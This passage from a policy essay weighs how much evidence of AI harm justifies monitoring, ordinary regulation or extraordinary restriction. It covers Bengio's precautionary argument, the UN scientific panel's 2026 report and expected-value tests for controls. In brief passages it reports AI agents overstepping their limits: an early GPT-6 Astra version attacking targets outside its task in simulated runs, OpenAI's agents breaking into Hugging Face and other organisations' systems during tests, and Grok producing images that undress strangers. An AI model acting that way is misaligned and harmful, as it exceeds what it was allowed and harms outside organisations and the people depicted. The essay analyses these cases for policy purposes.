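However, the paradox doesn't refute the claim that *present* risks are modest. If controls are keeping the harm low, the harm is still low. The paradox is an objection to the further conclusion that the controls were unnecessary. It isn't evidence of a hidden danger either, because anyone can claim afterwards that their precautions prevented a disaster. The way to test that claim is to find an equivalent of Italy, where the precautions were missing. Grok was one in January 2026, and the harm rose sharply. Waymo's low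 crash rates can't help with this question, because nobody has run the same cars without their controls.

### Models newer than the evidence

The reassuring studies are also becoming dated. Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for finding software flaws dates from February 2024, and they assumed that better models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. Hong and colleagues tested the models of mid-2025 and warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them would improve.

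The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the length of task leading models can complete 80% of the time, as METR measures it, was doubling about every four months. If that pace held, the tasks would have become roughly eight times longer in the 13 months after the laboratory trial ended. In September 2026, The Next Web reported the institute's tests of an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29% of simulated runs, compared with 6% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference could reflect greater skill or a greater tendency to exceed instructions, and either would be a reason for concern.

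A defender of the modest case can answer that impressive test results have often failed to predict real effects. Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam but could not do most of a lawyer's job. Experts and experienced forecasters made the same mistake about the laboratory trial, predicting that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, compared with 12% of the others.

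This answer is better for biology than for hacking. Even if a model can explain how to grow cells, a person with manual skill still has to do the work. A model that can break into a simulated network needs little more to attempt a real one, and OpenAI's agents had already done so by July 2026. The best evidence that present risks are modest therefore concerns a danger for which physical work is still an obstacle. The FBI's figures on fraud and hacking stop at the end of 2025, before most of the models that cause the greatest concern existed. 2025 was the first year in which the FBI counted AI separately, so its report on 2026 will give the first year-on-year comparison.

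## How much danger justifies concern

Governments are making decisions about AI now, but the FBI's figures for 2026 won't appear until 2027. Governments can act without knowing exactly how large the risk is, because the right response also depends on what a precaution costs and whether it works. A serious house fire is unlikely in any given year, but a smoke alarm is cheap enough to be worth buying anyway. An earthquake could do far more damage, but that doesn't justify buying an earthquake predictor that doesn't work.

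"Concern" about AI can mean anything from counting incidents to banning a product. The responses fall roughly into three levels.

| Response | Examples | Cost if the danger turns out to be small | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching and measuring | Counting incidents, testing models, giving outside experts access | Staff time and some loss of commercial secrecy | A plausible way for harm to happen |
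| Ordinary regulation | Making image services refuse to undress strangers, requiring monitors on agents during tests | Compliance costs and some refusals of honest requests | Documented harm and a control likely to reduce it at a reasonable price |
| Extraordinary restriction | Licensing every developer, banning open-weight models | Lost benefits for many people, and new powers that a government may keep | Strong evidence of severe harm, and of the failure of milder measures |

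The more harm a mistaken policy would do, the more evidence a government should have before adopting it. If it counts AI incidents for five years and finds few, it has wasted some salaries. If it bans open-weight models for five years without good reason, researchers and small companies lose useful tools. Counting incidents also provides the evidence for stronger action, so it makes no sense to demand proof of harm before measuring it.

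### What a control is worth

One way to judge a control is to compare its cost with the loss it prevents on average. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance each year that criminals use AI to cause a $1 billion loss, and that a control would halve that chance. The average loss would fall from $10 million a year to $5 million, so the control would be worth buying at $2 million a year. If the chance were 0.1% to begin with, the control would save $0.5 million a year and wouldn't be worth that price.

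The control breaks even when the chance of the loss is 0.4%, so a regulator only has to know whether the chance is above or below that. Suppose she thinks 1% and 0.1% are equally likely. On average the control would save $2.75 million a year, which is $0.75 million more than it costs, so she should buy it. If a study could tell her which figure was right, she would buy the control only if it was 1%, and her average gain would rise to $1.5 million a year. The study is therefore worth up to $0.75 million a year to her, even though nobody has yet shown that the danger is large.

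This expected-value test treats a $1 billion loss once a century as equal to a $10 million loss every year. That may suit a large insurer, but not a hospital that would close after the first disaster. The test also leaves out whether anyone can repair the damage. A bank can refund stolen money, but nobody can undo a death or be sure of deleting every copy of an abuse image.

The test also does not account for who bears the loss. If the AI company would bear only a tenth of the $1 billion loss, the control reduces the company's expected losses by $0.5 million but costs it $2 million. The company will sensibly decline the control, even though it would save society $5 million.

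The test is least useful when nobody can estimate the probability. If reasonable guesses run from 0.01% to 10%, the control saves somewhere between $50,000 and $50 million a year, and the test can justify either answer.

### Who has to prove what

Some people think society should err on the side of caution when the odds are unknown and the possible loss is enormous. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, makes this argument in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He is concerned with future AI that equals or exceeds human experts at nearly every mental task. He argues that companies are racing to build such systems and might succeed soon, but nobody knows how to make sure the systems would behave as their developers intend, and failure could be as bad as human extinction. He concludes that anyone who says there is nothing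 to worry about needs very strong evidence, and he finds that most arguments he has heard fall far short.

People who want to restrict something normally have to show that it does harm, but Bengio wants those who dismiss the danger of AI to show that it is absent. He writes that if everyone could cooperate perfectly, the world could avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating an AI that nobody controls. Because companies and countries compete, he calls for safety research, regulation and treaties.

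Critics compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of hell outweighs everything else. Bengio replies that the chance isn't tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the probability of extinction-level harm from AI at 5%. If that meant the death of all eight billion people, a measure that cut the risk by a hundredth, to 4.95%, would save four million lives on average. If the risk were one in a million, the same proportional cut would save 80. The expected benefit therefore depends heavily on the 5%, which is a summary of opinions. Bengio accepts that such polls can't determine policy alone but considers them an important signal.

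The standard objection to precaution is that it can also cause harm. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes how AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease, which together with an existing network of care saved thousands from preventable blindness. A rule against using AI until someone had proved it harmless would have delayed that screening. Taken strictly, the precautionary principle can forbid both building advanced AI, because it might cause a disaster, and not building it, because that might leave the world without a treatment for the next pandemic.

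Bengio's version is less strict than this. He wants to weigh benefits against risks, and he thinks finding a cure for cancer a little later is acceptable if it lowers the chance of everyone dying. An eye-screening program is also nothing like the systems he fears. But his answer assumes that delay improves safety. If a careful company slows down and a careless rival overtakes it, society loses the benefits and may be no safer.

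Governments have also been cautious about the wrong things. In their essay on extraordinary intervention for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Officials feared that criminals would use encryption to hide their messages from the police. The courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

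When a loss would be permanent and nobody can estimate its likelihood, precaution supports paying for research and for measures that are easy to reverse. It gives much less support for drastic action against fraud or bad advice, where the losses are limited and people can learn from them.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

Governments that prefer to wait for better evidence face what Bengio and colleagues call the *evidence dilemma*. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations in the review, so they don't say which mistake is worse.

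The dilemma is much milder for ordinary harms than for hypothetical ones. Bengio and colleagues report robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and from weaknesses in cybersecurity, even though nobody has good figures on how common some of these harms are. The evidence on risks from future abilities consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A regulator can respond to fake intimate images today without worrying that she is acting too early, but she would have that worry about responding to the risk of an AI escaping human control.

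The 40-member United Nations panel, which the General Assembly created in 2025, reached similar conclusions in its first report, published in July 2026. It found that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It described the potential benefits as enormous and saw considerable risks in "rapid, unchecked deployment", which comes close to saying that AI is dangerous unless controlled. But the panel also found that existing measures for governing AI, of which it counted more than 40 types, from laws to voluntary codes, are fragmented and rarely include checks on whether they work.

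The panel also admitted large gaps in its knowledge. It could not say how far AI raises the risk of a biological attack by terrorists or other private groups, or reach a clear conclusion about jobs. It called the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". The two reports do not independently confirm each other on this point, because Bengio co-chairs the panel and the United Nations report cites the International AI Safety Report for the dilemma. But the panel's members come from countries that agree on little else about AI, including the United States, China and Russia, and they broadly endorsed the findings, though not every point.

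Public statements about the report went further than the report did. According to UN News (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait". That was his own advice, since the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* reports Bengio's remark that science cannot guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. This is true, but by Herley's reasoning about computer security, so it is of most technologies. The lack of a guarantee is a good reason to keep monitoring AI, but it doesn't by itself justify forbidding anything.

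Part of the dilemma comes from secrecy, which governments can reduce. The panel observed that government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share, so confidence in safety largely depends on the developers' goodwill. In late November, Business Standard summarised an Axios report that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely. Some researchers questioned whether to train stronger models before safety methods improve. Outsiders can't check these accounts. If they are accurate, the companies already hold some of the missing evidence, and a law giving independent testers access would reveal it sooner than waiting for an accident would.

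In his latest proposal, on 23 November, Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, including common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. Most of the proposal is about measuring risk, with some ordinary regulation to make companies cooperate.

Governments can also decide in advance how they would respond to particular evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises certain safeguards once a model shows a certain ability. A legislature could write the same kind of condition into law and add an expiry date, so that a rule based on weak evidence would lapse unless the evidence improved. An independent party must judge whether a model has met such conditions, as the disagreement between METR and Anthropic over warning thresholds showed.

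### When an intervention becomes extraordinary

Narayanan and Kapoor describe three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It acts on harm that people anticipate, not harm that has already happened.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal processes of government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

They use these marks to place interventions on a spectrum. An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three, and the more it has, the stronger its justification should be. An intervention is also more extraordinary if a less restrictive one would work. They place voluntary testing before release low on the scale and consider American export controls on AI chips modest. A licensing system that let officials decide which models anyone may publish would rank much higher.

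A bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing shows how a proposal can move down the scale. Its first draft would have made it a crime for anyone, including chemistry teachers and librarians, to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions.

The marks are a useful checklist, but they fit misuse better than accidents. If a fraudster uses a chatbot, one can reasonably hold the fraudster responsible and say the developer only made a tool. But no outsider misused anything when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A law requiring monitors on such tests would respond to harm that had already happened and would bind the company that caused it. If a legislature passed it in the usual way, it would therefore have none of the three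 marks.

Acting on anticipated harm isn't always extraordinary. Drug companies have to show that a new medicine is safe before they sell it, and few people regard this requirement as an emergency power. It has become normal because legislatures set it up openly, regulators apply known tests, and the public remembers drugs such as thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects. Conversely, a normal process can produce a drastic restriction, as it would if a parliament banned all open-weight models after a proper debate.

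### Whether ordinary harm is enough

Even without considering catastrophe, the kinds of misuse and accident that have already happened easily justify measuring how often they occur. The best argument against this is that reporting duties can produce misleading counts and give companies a reason to read private conversations. The United Nations panel noted that no common standard exists for studying how people use AI while protecting their privacy. These problems are a reason to design the reporting carefully. Some organisations learned that agents had broken into their systems only because a developer told them, so without a duty to look and to report, nobody can find out how often this happens.

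The case for ordinary regulation is strong where a known control is missing and the harm is plain. Three rival chatbots refused the requests that Grok fulfilled, so a rule requiring such refusals would demand only what competitors already do. Opponents can answer that fraud and harassment are already illegal, that most of the harm would happen without AI, and that hasty rules may burden honest users for years. The second objection applies more to some controls than to others. A rule for chatbots can prevent only the fraud that chatbots add, which may be a small part of the $893 million in AI-related losses that Americans reported in 2025. A check at the bank stops a fraudulent payment whoever wrote the email, so its benefit should be measured against all fraud. Preventing 1% of the $17.7 billion total would save about $177 million a year.

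Ordinary harm justifies specific rules, such as requiring models to refuse requests for intimate images, monitoring agents and improving checks on payments, but it doesn't justify regulating every use of AI in the same way.

Extraordinary restriction is harder to defend on these grounds. The best argument for it concerns open-weight image models that people adapt to make sexual images of children. Nobody can recall the models, punishing an offender doesn't remove the pictures, and the victim may have to live with them for decades. This is a serious argument for forbidding people to publish models adapted for that purpose, and perhaps for making developers test whether their models can make such images before release. It doesn't justify banning all open-weight models, most of which have nothing to do with such images.

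A broad restriction could also cause losses larger than the measured financial harm from AI, even if each user lost little. More than a billion people use conversational AI each week. If a restriction made it worth one dollar less a year to each of them, the total loss would exceed all the AI-related losses reported to the FBI. The comparison is rough, because the FBI counts only reported American losses and no sum of money represents the abuse of a child.

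Supporters of broad restriction can reply that the accidents of 2026 matter more as warnings than for the damage they did. An airline regulator doesn't wait for a crash if the same valve keeps failing in flight. Such warnings are a good reason to stop a particular developer's tests until it has repaired its controls and let outsiders check the repair. To justify halting development everywhere, supporters would need separate evidence that the next failures will be much worse and that repairs won't keep up.
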